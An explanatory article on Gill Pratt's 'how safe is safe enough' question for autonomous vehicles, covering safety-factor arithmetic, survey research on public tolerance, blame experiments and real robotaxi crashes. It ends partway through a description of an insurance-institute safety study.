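# Gill Pratt on "how safe is safe enough" for autonomous vehicles

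## What Pratt argued in 2017

An autonomous vehicle drives itself without human supervision, at least in some places and conditions. However good these vehicles become, some will crash and kill people, so somebody has to decide how safe they must be before they may drive among the public. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), asked the audience at Toyota's press conference at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas, "How safe is safe enough?" He doubted that people would accept machines that killed as many road users as human drivers do, and he was not sure they would accept even half as many deaths.

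Pratt, a roboticist and former professor, came to Toyota from DARPA, the US military's research agency. There he was the architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a multiyear competition in disaster robotics described in *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026). According to his official Toyota biography, *Dr. Gill Pratt*, he became TRI's founding chief executive in January 2016.

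Pratt spent much of the speech clarifying what "autonomous" means, using the J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineers' association, which defines five levels of driving automation. At Level 1, the car helps with steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but a human must supervise constantly and may have to take over with a second or two of warning. At Level 3, the human may read or text but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car drives alone within set limits, which can include area, speed, time of day and weather. At Level 5, it drives alone everywhere. Pratt said nobody in the car or software industries was close to Level 5, but he thought several manufacturers would likely have Level 4 vehicles running in specific locations within a decade.

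### From 35,000 deaths to 17,500

Pratt's argument about safety takes up only a few lines of the transcript, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). He said that about 35,000 people had died on US highways the year before in crashes involving vehicles that humans controlled. He asked the audience to imagine a fully autonomous car exactly as safe, on average, as a human driver. The same number of people would die each year, now "at the hands of a machine", but the country would gain more convenience, less traffic and less damage to the environment. On whether people would accept this, he said, "Rationally, perhaps the answer should be yes," but he and his colleagues thought that people were unlikely to accept it emotionally.

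Pratt next considered a machine twice as safe as a human-driven car, which would halve the toll to 17,500 deaths a year. This time he did not give his own judgment. He said that people had historically shown "nearly zero-tolerance" when a faulty machine hurt or killed someone, and that the artificial intelligence in these cars was unavoidably imperfect.

Pratt thought it might be reasonable to accept machines that only match human drivers, but he predicted that people would refuse them. Surveys and the public's reactions to crashes can test that prediction, though not whether refusing would be reasonable. His prediction was firmer for 35,000 deaths than for 17,500, where he left the audience to draw the conclusion. He gave no example from history to support the word "historically".

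A month later, before Congress, Pratt gave the missing quantity a name: a "safety factor" that multiplies human performance. Call it *k*, the number of times safer than human drivers a vehicle is. If autonomous vehicles drove all the miles that Americans drive now, then

deaths per year = 35,000 / *k*

| Safety factor *k* | Deaths per year | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 0 |
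| 2 | 17,500 | 17,500 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 31,500 |

The gains shrink quickly as *k* rises. Going from a factor of 1 to a factor of 2 saves 17,500 people a year, while going from 5 to 10 saves another 3,500. A public that rejected vehicles with a factor of 2 and waited for a factor of 10 would give up more than half of the eventual benefit during the wait. The formula overstates the benefit because it assumes that autonomous vehicles do all the driving. Pratt expected it to take decades for a significant share of the US fleet to reach Level 4. If autonomous vehicles with a factor of 2 drove a tenth of the miles, deaths would fall only to 33,250.

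Pratt used the term on February 14, 2017, at a House subcommittee hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Self-Driving Cars*, 2018). Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky had asked the witnesses whether self-driving cars must be perfect before going on the highway. Michael Ableson of General Motors answered that nobody can prove perfection statistically. He thought the parties should agree on metrics for showing that a vehicle is better than human drivers, and that a vehicle that passes is fit to deploy without proof of perfection. That amounts to a threshold just above *k* = 1.

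Pratt worried that such a threshold would be too low. If human drivers killed 35,000 people a year and machines would kill 34,999, he doubted that the public would accept the machines: "I think the answer might be no." The example is deliberately extreme (*k* is about 1.00003). He admitted that Toyota did not know what the factor had to be, and said the company wanted to work it out with government. Survey researchers have since tried to estimate it.

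### Why a machine's mistake feels different

Pratt explained the reason most fully at the same trade show, in a conversation with Evan Ackerman of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy* quotes him as saying that when people hear that a human driver has crashed, they put themselves in the driver's shoes and think, "I could have made that mistake." Pratt feared that with a machine "the empathy won't be there" and people would expect perfection. He repeated the idea twice at the hearing, telling Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida that "our ability to empathize and forgive will be low".

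In Pratt's explanation, people empathize with whoever caused the crash, not with the victim. The explanation works well for a driver who glanced away for a second, but less well for a drunk driver, since few people want to imagine themselves driving drunk and the law does not forgive it. Pratt presented the idea as a worry and cited no experiment to support it.

Pratt told Ackerman that planes are by far the safest way to travel per mile, yet a plane crash sets off an exaggerated response, with heavy news coverage and passengers who fear for their own flight. This comparison supports part of his argument, since it shows that public fear can be out of proportion to the death rate. But investigators often trace plane crashes to human pilots, so the reaction can hardly come only from a lack of empathy for machines. Many deaths at once and passengers' lack of control would explain it at least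 as well. People also keep flying in enormous numbers, which suggests that alarm after a crash is different from a lasting refusal to fly.

Ackerman repeated his argument that if autonomous cars are even 1 percent safer than humans, we should be using them. On Pratt's figures, that would save 350 lives a year. "From a rational point of view, you're exactly right," Pratt replied, "but it's an emotional thing". He said the bar might be 1 percent, 10 percent or ten times better than human driving, but "it's not our role as technologists to tell society what the answer is". He thought government and everyone the cars would affect should decide, and that until they did, developers should be very careful about introducing technology out of line with what society expects. He similarly told the subcommittee that policymakers would have to answer the question before companies could deploy.

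Pratt did not account for the deaths that waiting could cause. If Ackerman is right about what is rational, each year that developers wait for society to decide means 350 additional deaths if the car is 1 percent safer, or 17,500 if it is twice as safe, assuming full adoption. The best defence of waiting is probably that introducing the technology too early may provoke a backlash that delays it by more time than the early start gained. Pratt's warning about expectations suggests this argument, though he did not make it explicitly. A company with a large business in human-driven cars also loses less by waiting than a start-up with nothing else to sell.

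### The trouble with handing back control

Pratt distrusted one possible way around the problem, which was to let the car drive and keep a human ready to take over. He spent more of his speech on this idea than on the 35,000 deaths.

Pratt concluded that Level 3 might be as difficult to build as Level 4. A driver who is deep in a text message needs time to look up and work out what is going on, and research shows that this takes longer the longer people have been away from the task. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 100 feet every second, so if it has to give 15 seconds of warning, it must detect trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. Pratt called that "extremely hard to guarantee", and he told Ackerman that lidar, the laser sensor many test vehicles use, still detected distant cars far less well than human eyes do. A Level 3 car must also never miss a situation that calls for a hand-off,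 because nobody else is watching the road.

At Level 2, a person is supposed to monitor the driving, and Pratt objected that people are bad at this. He cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in 1948 published an experiment with a clock whose single hand occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. The longer people watched, the more double jumps they missed, even with their eyes on the dial. Pratt showed his audience such a clock for 20 seconds, had them clap at the double jumps, and asked how well they thought they would do over two hours.

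In the interview, Pratt argued that drivers become less prepared to take over as the technology improves. He described a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles. Someone who keeps each car for 100,000 miles would face such an emergency about once in every two cars, after years without one, and would be completely unready for it. He saw the same weakness in proposals for a remote operator in a call centre, who would also have to respond to a crisis within seconds. He thought this might be very difficult, though he did not call it impossible.

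Others at the hearing shared the concern about Level 3. Anders Karrberg said that Volvo would go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. Nidhi Kalra of the research organisation RAND thought skipping Level 3 was defensible because some evidence suggested that Level 3 could increase crashes, but she considered the evidence too thin to justify a ban. Pratt did not call Level 2 a bad idea. Long-haul truckers have comparatively good safety records, and he wondered whether mild distractions such as two-way radio help to keep them alert. Loupia (2026) reports in *Toyota veut des voitures capables de presque conduire toutes seules dès 2028* that Toyota plans a supervised "Level 2++" system for private cars from 2028.

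### Guardian and Chauffeur

In the meantime, Pratt proposed having the machine monitor the human instead of the reverse. TRI was developing two systems, Chauffeur, which does all the driving, and Guardian, which leaves the driving to a person, hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and steps in only when it anticipates a crash. Guardian may first warn the driver with lights and sounds, and then brakes or steers if necessary. Pratt counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian. The two systems used basically the same perception and planning software, so work on one helped the other.

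Guardian can save lives long before anyone has built a good Chauffeur, because it has to cope only with the worst moments, while a car that drives alone has to cope with every mile. It also relies on machines for vigilance, which they are good at, and leaves the human to judge other people's intentions. Pratt told Ackerman that it was "just false" to think that driverless cars were the only way for autonomy to save lives.

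Guardian also avoids much of the problem of public tolerance, although Pratt did not make this connection in 2017. If Guardian fails to prevent a crash while a person is driving, the mistake is still a human one, the kind he thought people forgive. The exception is a crash that Guardian causes by intervening when it should not have.

### Before and after the speech

Pratt had made part of this argument a year earlier. At CES in January 2016, according to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2016 CES* (2016), he said that society tolerates a lot of human error but expects machines to be "nearly perfect". He called for "trillion-mile reliability", a figure he based on Toyota's fleet. Toyota sells about 10 million vehicles a year and each lasts about 10 years, so roughly 100 million are in service at any time. Each travels about 10,000 miles a year, so together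 they travel about a trillion miles a year. Even if only a tiny share of those miles are difficult, that is still a great many.

The figure of a trillion miles a year helps explain why a carmaker would worry about a factor of 1, meaning software that drives as well as people do and no better. At one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, that distance means 10,000 deaths a year, and Toyota would have to answer for all of them if its software were driving.

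By January 2019 Guardian had become the main work of the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). In TRI's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), Pratt opened with a three-car crash on Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which a TRI test car had recorded while a human was driving it. Nobody was hurt. His engineers recreated the scene in simulation and then on a test track, and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate out of the way. He described a new way of sharing control, borrowed from fighter jets, in which the car nudges drivers back as they near the limit of what is safe, without switching abruptly from human to machine control. He was a little less gloomy about public acceptance than in 2017. He said society might take "considerable time" to accept the deaths that Chauffeur systems would still cause, and that meanwhile the industry had "a moral obligation"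 to save as many lives as it could. He also expected Guardian to build public trust over time.

At the Ride AI conference in April 2025, Pratt called it a myth that we need autonomy because people drive terribly. "Human driving is incredibly good", he said, according to the transcript, *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* (2025), with 100 million miles between deaths in the United States. He gave part of the credit to safety technology already in cars. The figure is the 2017 toll expressed as a rate, since 35,000 deaths at one per 100 million miles comes to 3.5 trillion miles of driving a year. A vehicle twice as safe would have to average 200 million miles between deaths, and one ten times as safe a billion. In 2017 Pratt had presented the human record as a tragedy that machines might halve, but he now presented it as an achievement for technology to build on. He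 did not return in that talk to what the public would tolerate.

Pratt's April 2026 interview with *IEEE Spectrum* was about humanoid robots. He warned that hype and the limits of machine reasoning still stood in the way of useful deployment, according to Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*. On cars, TRI vice president Avinash Balachandran argued that year for assisting drivers as an alternative to replacing them with robotaxis, in MOVEMNT's *Human centred AI and the importance of a user led autonomous approach* (2026). Toyota is now pursuing both courses. In October it announced that it would build autonomous cars for the robotaxi company Waymo, with testing in Japan to begin in 2027 (Toyota, 2026).

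## Surveys of how much safer people want autonomous vehicles to be

In 2017 Pratt said that Toyota did not know what safety factor the public would demand. Liu, Yang and Xu, three researchers in China, concluded in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019, first published online in 2018) that people want autonomous vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

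### Reading a factor off two curves

Interviewers in Tianjin approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly gave each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving traffic. After the researchers threw out careless answers, 239 people remained in the human-driven group and 260 in the self-driving group. Everyone read some real road statistics and then judged a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, rather than saying how many times safer self-driving vehicles should be. The fatal risks ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For each risk, respondents chose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

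The team counted the last two answers as acceptance and plotted the share of people who accepted each risk against its frequency. On a logarithmic scale the points for each group fell close to a straight line:

share accepting = *a* − *b* log(*f*)

Here *f* is the yearly risk of death, and *a* and *b* are constants the team fitted separately for each kind of vehicle. The line for self-driving vehicles was lower, meaning that fewer people accepted the same risk. The factor is the risk that a given share of the public accepts from human drivers divided by the risk that the same share accepts from self-driving vehicles. Half of the Tianjin respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people per year from human drivers but only 0.5 per million from self-driving vehicles, a factor of 4.2. Averaged over shares from 30 to 80 percent, the factor was 4.7.

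Reducing the 35,000 American deaths in Pratt's example by a factor of 4 would leave 8,750 deaths a year, and a factor of 5 would leave 7,000. The toll later rose above 40,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, then fell to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to Rafe and Das (2026) in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*. Applying the same factors to the 2025 figure would leave about 7,300 to 9,200 deaths.

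The factor in this conversion compares two levels of risk that respondents said they would tolerate, both far below the real death rate. The World Health Organization estimates that China's roads kill about 188 people per million each year, roughly 90 times the risk that half of the respondents would accept from human drivers. The fitted line implies that if autonomous vehicles were five times as safe as Chinese drivers, most respondents would still call the risk hard to accept or unacceptable, and would mind it about as much as they mind present traffic. The American figure therefore means that 7,000 to 8,750 deaths caused by autonomous vehicles might trouble people about as much as 35,000 caused by human drivers, if the Tianjin ratio holds in the United States.

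Liu and his co-authors also proposed a much stricter "broadly acceptable" level, about a hundred times safer than current traffic. A summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), compares that level with rail and commercial aviation. It would mean about 350 deaths a year in the United States. People use human-driven traffic every day even though it falls far short of that level. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu said the results came from a single survey and were "not conclusive".

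### When the car is exactly as safe as a person

Liu then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, set the two countries side by side:

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven risk that half accept (deaths per million people per year) | 10 | 2.1 |
| Self-driving risk that half accept (same unit) | 2.2 | 0.5 |
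| Actual road deaths (same unit) | 85 | 188 |
| Average factor for deaths | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Average factor for injuries | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Average factor for property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Korean respondents accepted four to five times as much risk as the Tianjin respondents from either kind of vehicle, but the ratio between the two kinds was nearly the same for deaths. This is a good reason to trust the ratio more than the absolute levels.

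The same paper tested Pratt's first case, in which the machine is only as safe as human drivers. The team asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride. Some read that a human driver had the average safety of all human drivers, and others read the same about a self-driving car. On a scale of 1 to 10, the students rated the acceptability of the trip's risk at 5.44 with the human and 4.71 with the machine. Among 273 Korean students, the scores were 4.57 and 4.01, and willingness to ride fell further, from 6.12 to 4.64. Pratt was right that people accept risk less readily from a machine, but the gap in acceptability was well under one point, which is too small to call zero tolerance.

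Another 120 Koreans then rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average driver. Their acceptance of the risk was 4.61, almost equal to the 4.62 for the human-driven taxi. This is consistent with the factor of 4 to 5 but does not establish it, because nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have been accepted as readily.

The evidence is mixed on Pratt's claim that the public's resistance is emotional. Liu, Wang and Vincent measured both fear and trust. In their statistical analysis, lower trust, but not fear, accounted for people's lower acceptance of the risk, while fear accounted for more of their reluctance to ride than low trust did. Respondents feared a self-driving taxi more than a human-driven one even when it was described as five times as safe. "Emotional" therefore seems to describe refusing to ride better than refusing to tolerate the risk.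 However, they measured feelings and judgments in the same questionnaire, so the study cannot show which caused which. Low trust may also reflect reasonable doubt about the safety claim respondents were given.

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) used Pew Research Center data to sort 5,255 American adults by their attitudes to artificial intelligence. Here too, whether people thought AI would drive better or worse than humans depended on how much they trusted AI, not on how worried they were about it.

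### Where the estimate stands now

Recent British surveys complicate the idea of a single safety threshold. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use vehicles that were less safe, as safe, or safer than the "careful and competent" human driver of British law. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 3.7 percent would use a vehicle slightly less safe than that driver, 36.8 percent one equally safe, 56.5 percent one slightly safer, and about three in four one much safer. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely almost doubled when people were told to expect 10 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries instead of no change.

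These answers look more lenient than the ones from Tianjin. A majority was willing at "slightly safer", and more than a third did not ask for any improvement. But the careful and competent driver is supposed to be better than average, so "equally safe" already includes a margin of unknown size, and nobody can convert "much safer" into a factor. The British figures do show that acceptance rises with each level of safety, with about a quarter of people still unwilling at the highest level.

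For the British Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed that baseline in workshops with experts available. Most rejected the average driver as a standard. They accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant a higher standard, and the share who thought it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38 percent before the workshops to 73 percent after. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed, saying that we give human drivers "a certain level of leniency" and should give automated cars the same chance. The workshops were small and unrepresentative, but they gave participants time to think about the question.

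Zhang and Steinbach report in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* that U.S. drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, and that malfunction was their most common worry. None of these newer studies produces a factor that could replace 4 to 5, which remains the best available estimate for two Asian samples. The safer claim is only that most people want a factor clearly above 1.

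These findings all rest on hypothetical questions, which have known weaknesses. People find very small probabilities hard to judge, as Liu and his colleagues acknowledge, and few can intuitively tell a risk of one death in a million from one in ten million. Many also do not know how dangerous human driving is. Official figures put deaths and serious injuries on British roads at 29,711 in 2023, but the average guess in Suraci's sample was 11,402. People who think roads are less than half as dangerous as they are will see less need for autonomous vehicles. Each sample also came from a single country, city or university, and nobody has shown that a ratio found in one place, such as Tianjin, applies in another, such as Texas.

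Experience with autonomous vehicles may be what most affects how safe people want them to be. The Chinese and Korean respondents could not yet ride in one, and the British participants said their demands for proof might change considerably once the cars were familiar. Riders in the United States express more confidence than non-riders, though people who choose to ride were probably more confident to begin with.

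### Drivers who think they are better than average

A less sentimental explanation than Pratt's is that drivers compare the car with themselves. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* gives the example of a car 10 percent safer than average, which has nine accidents for every ten that average drivers cause. Someone who drives much better than average would be less safe in that car and would be right to refuse it. But most drivers believe they drive that well, a tendency psychologists call the better-than-average effect.

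In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) asked American drivers online how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car should be. Most wanted it to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. The answer about public roads is the most relevant to Pratt, who was asking what society would tolerate rather than what people would buy.

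Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, took the idea further in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, the typical respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did, which amounts to claiming a safety factor of about 3. Only 11 percent would ride in an autonomous vehicle that was 10 percent safer than the average driver, and the better people thought they drove, the more they demanded of the car. The second study switched to percentile ranks, because many people may have read the first scale that way. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. (Ranks do not convert into a safety factor, since they leave out how much safer one driver is than the next.)

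The third study weakens this explanation, which otherwise looks like a strong rival to Pratt's. Shariff and his colleagues taught half of the participants about the better-than-average effect, and their average self-rating fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human ride-share drivers, but not detectably less demanding of autonomous vehicles. An inflated self-image may go along with high demands on machines without causing them, perhaps because some people give high answers to every question.

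In the same study, participants wanted a human ride-share driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, but an autonomous vehicle to be safer than 79 percent. An inflated view of their own driving cannot explain this gap, because the passenger isn't driving in either case. Shariff and his colleagues attribute it to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. That term is more a name for the pattern than an explanation of it, and the lack of empathy Pratt describes could be one of the causes.

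The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin combined the two explanations in a July 2026 essay, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He argues that people measure machines against "an idealized version of ourselves". He also thinks that forgiveness needs someone who could have acted differently, and that a machine's crash leaves nobody to forgive. He offers no experiment to separate the two ideas.

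### Who gets the blame

If people cannot forgive machines, we would expect them to blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake. Researchers have tested this many times, with inconsistent results.

Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car, with one driving and the other able to step in. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the preprint of a paper published in 2020, reports that participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human when both made an error. When the only error was a needless intervention, they blamed a machine that intervened about as much as a human who did. Both results are evidence against Pratt's view, but they apply less well to a robotaxi because it has no human driver to blame.

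*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) later found the opposite. Its two studies gave 515 people stories in which a single driver, human or machine, made a mistake and crashed. Overall, participants blamed the machine more for the same mistake, although in the second study the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. Participants also thought the machine was more likely to make a mistake, so disappointed expectations do not seem to explain the extra blame.

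The largest of these experiments suggests that people blame self-driving cars more than human drivers partly because they lack details about the crash. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a crash at a busy intersection that injured the driver of another car. Knowing little else, participants gave a self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and a human taxi driver 59.8. The gap disappeared after they learned more, including whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it.

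Pratt's "I could have made that mistake" best fits the version of the story in which the driver neither wanted nor foresaw the crash and tried to prevent it. In that version, the human received 42.8 points and the machine 51.6. The difference somewhat supports Pratt's view, but the two groups had only 40 and 45 people, and their answers varied widely.

The difference was much larger when Stojilović and colleagues asked about the company behind the car, which received 68.4 points if the car drove itself and 34.8 if a human taxi driver was at the wheel. Public anger after a robotaxi crash may therefore come less from a lack of sympathy for software than from having a company to hold responsible. Blame can also shift to people who deserve it less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 mock jurors about harm from generative AI, not cars, and 36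 percent put some of the fault on the AI. When those jurors learned that the law does not allow this, they often moved the AI's share to the user or the victim.

### Is the stricter demand only emotional?

Pratt and Ackerman agreed in 2017 that a rational public would accept any improvement over human drivers. That goes too far, because there are rational reasons to want autonomous vehicles to be safer by a wider margin.

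A software fault can affect every vehicle that runs the software, so it can do harm on a scale that no single motorist could, although the company can also correct it everywhere at once. In June 2026, Slotkin writes, Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles after several of them entered stretches of highway that were closed for construction. If a vehicle's true safety factor is 2, including rare fleet-wide failures, that figure already accounts for this danger, but nobody knows the true factor of new software. A person who hears "twice as safe" and asks for more may be allowing for the chance that the estimate is wrong. This seems to be the best argument for a stricter standard, and it weakens as evidence accumulates.

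Autonomous vehicles can also be safer on average but more dangerous for some road users. In an invented example, human drivers kill 28,000 vehicle occupants and 7,000 pedestrians a year, while autonomous vehicles would kill 10,000 occupants and 7,500 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but more pedestrians would die. Pedestrians would have good grounds to object, and a separate safety requirement for each group of road users would address their objection better than a higher overall safety factor.

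Other reasons for demanding more safety are weaker. Bystanders did not choose the risk, and people generally tolerate less danger from things that are new or beyond their control. But pedestrians do not choose the risk from drunk drivers either, and Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed autonomous vehicles more favourably than drivers did. The companies also profit from the vehicles, and participants in the British workshops distrusted their safety claims for that reason. That supports independent testing and making companies pay for the harm they cause. But taxi and trucking firms profit from human driving, so it is harder to see why profit should change how many deaths are acceptable.

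Part of the demand for extra safety is hard to defend. Shariff and his colleagues describe an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of failing to one with a 1 percent chance of failing and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. The participants accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being hurt by something meant to protect them. Preferring 35,000 deaths caused by people to 17,500 caused by machines is the same kind of choice.

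Extra deaths during a delay matter as much as deaths caused by a robotaxi, even though nobody can tell afterwards whom the vehicles would have saved. Liu, Wang and Vincent accept this, and warn that requiring vehicles to be four to five times as safe could lead to many deaths and keep the vehicles from getting the road experience they need to become that safe. They do not intend regulators to use their figures immediately. Doubts about the evidence or about who bears the risk can justify holding back a vehicle that a company says is twice as safe, but once good evidence has settled both doubts, it is hard to justify making people wait for one that is five times as safe.

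## How the public and regulators reacted to real crashes

Since 2018 people have had real crashes to judge as well as imagined ones. If Pratt was right about near-zero tolerance, one death or serious injury should be enough to end a programme, however good its average record. A service that kept growing after its vehicles were in serious crashes would be evidence against him. A clean test would need a death that the software plainly caused, in a fleet with a good record, at a company that was honest about it. None of the best-known crashes meets all three conditions, so it matters what else went wrong in each.

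### The Uber death in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing everywhere, and Arizona's governor soon barred it from resuming in the state. Quartz reported that Toyota, which had no part in the crash, also suspended its Chauffeur tests on public roads within days. A Toyota spokesman said the death might affect the company's test drivers emotionally. This reaction to a single death was much as Pratt would have expected.

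The Uber Volvo that hit Herzberg had a human safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over when needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had been looking at her phone and gave her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but did not identify her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The crash was a failure of the arrangement Pratt had warned about a year earlier, in which a person monitors a machine that seldom needs help. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

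Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes, this one and a later one involving Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down programmes. They are right about public confidence. The American motoring association AAA found that 73 percent of drivers were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car that spring, up from 63 percent a few months before. Their claim about shutdowns is too simple for Uber, which resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020, when it was cutting costs.

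Tempe is part of the Phoenix metropolitan area, where Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 92 million miles there without a human driver, more than in any other city. If the public had no tolerance for a machine's mistakes, it would probably not have allowed this in an area where a self-driving car had recently killed someone.

An experiment that Quartz described after the crash gives Pratt better support. In 2016, researchers at the University of Wisconsin asked 160 students to forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms, with advice from either a computer or a human specialist. The students trusted both equally at first. After a run of bad advice, their use of the computer fell from 70 percent to less than 45 percent, while their reliance on the human fell by only about 5 percent. Scheduling errors are much less serious than deaths,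 but the students forgave the computer less readily than the human, which is the pattern Pratt had in mind.

### Toyota's shuttle at the Paralympics

On August 26, 2021, one of the Toyota e-Palette shuttles that carried athletes around the Paralympic village in Tokyo hit Aramitsu Kitazono, a Japanese judo competitor with impaired vision, on a pedestrian crossing. He had cuts and bruises and missed his event. Toyota suspended the shuttles, and its president, Akio Toyoda, apologised and said that autonomous vehicles were not yet realistic for ordinary roads.

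Toyota restarted the service within a week, with more staff at crossings and more control for the operators on board. An operator had been steering the shuttle around a corner with a joystick when it hit Kitazono, so we can learn little from the crash about what people forgive in software. It does show how exposed a carmaker feels, since the head of the company publicly apologized for a collision at about a mile an hour.

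### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped. The pedestrian survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

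Of all the crashes so far, this one looks most like Pratt's prediction coming true. A human driver hit the woman first and fled the scene, but the anger went mostly to the robotaxi. However, Cruise had also failed to tell regulators fully about how the robotaxi dragged her. California fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful, and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), penalised it for incomplete crash reports. Nobody can separate the reaction to the injury from the reaction to the concealment. Nobody outside the company knows whether Cruise had a good average safety record either, because it never published full figures for the miles its cars drove.

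The same state regulators that shut out the company let its competitor, Waymo, keep growing in San Francisco. Waymo drove 2.5 million driverless miles there in 2023 and 13.5 million in 2024.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024, 170.7 million by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. By August it was carrying passengers in about a dozen American cities.

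In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept driving past stopped school buses, and the same month many of them froze at San Francisco intersections during a power cut. Officials in Austin had logged 31 incidents involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 when the Dallas Observer (2026) checked their public tally. The newspaper also describes a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in the city on March 1. A June recall over construction zones covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

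The incident closest to Pratt's scenario happened on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the child entered the road quickly from between stopped vehicles, and the car, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but did not stop in time. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and Waymo kept adding miles faster than ever. Regulators have treated these problems much as they treat defects in ordinary cars, by investigating and requiring repairs.

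Growth of this kind is good evidence that the public tolerates robotaxis, but weaker evidence that it approves of them. A robotaxi company needs only enough riders to fill its cars and a state that lets it operate, and it can have both even if most people in a city dislike the vehicles.

### How safe the cars have been

Pratt asked about vehicles with a known safety factor, so Waymo's growth is evidence against him only to the extent that we know Waymo's safety factor. The best independent estimate came in July 2026 from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

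Their main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different things. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any physical contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers took 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which left 736. They read each written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the side of the car. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if somebody only complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

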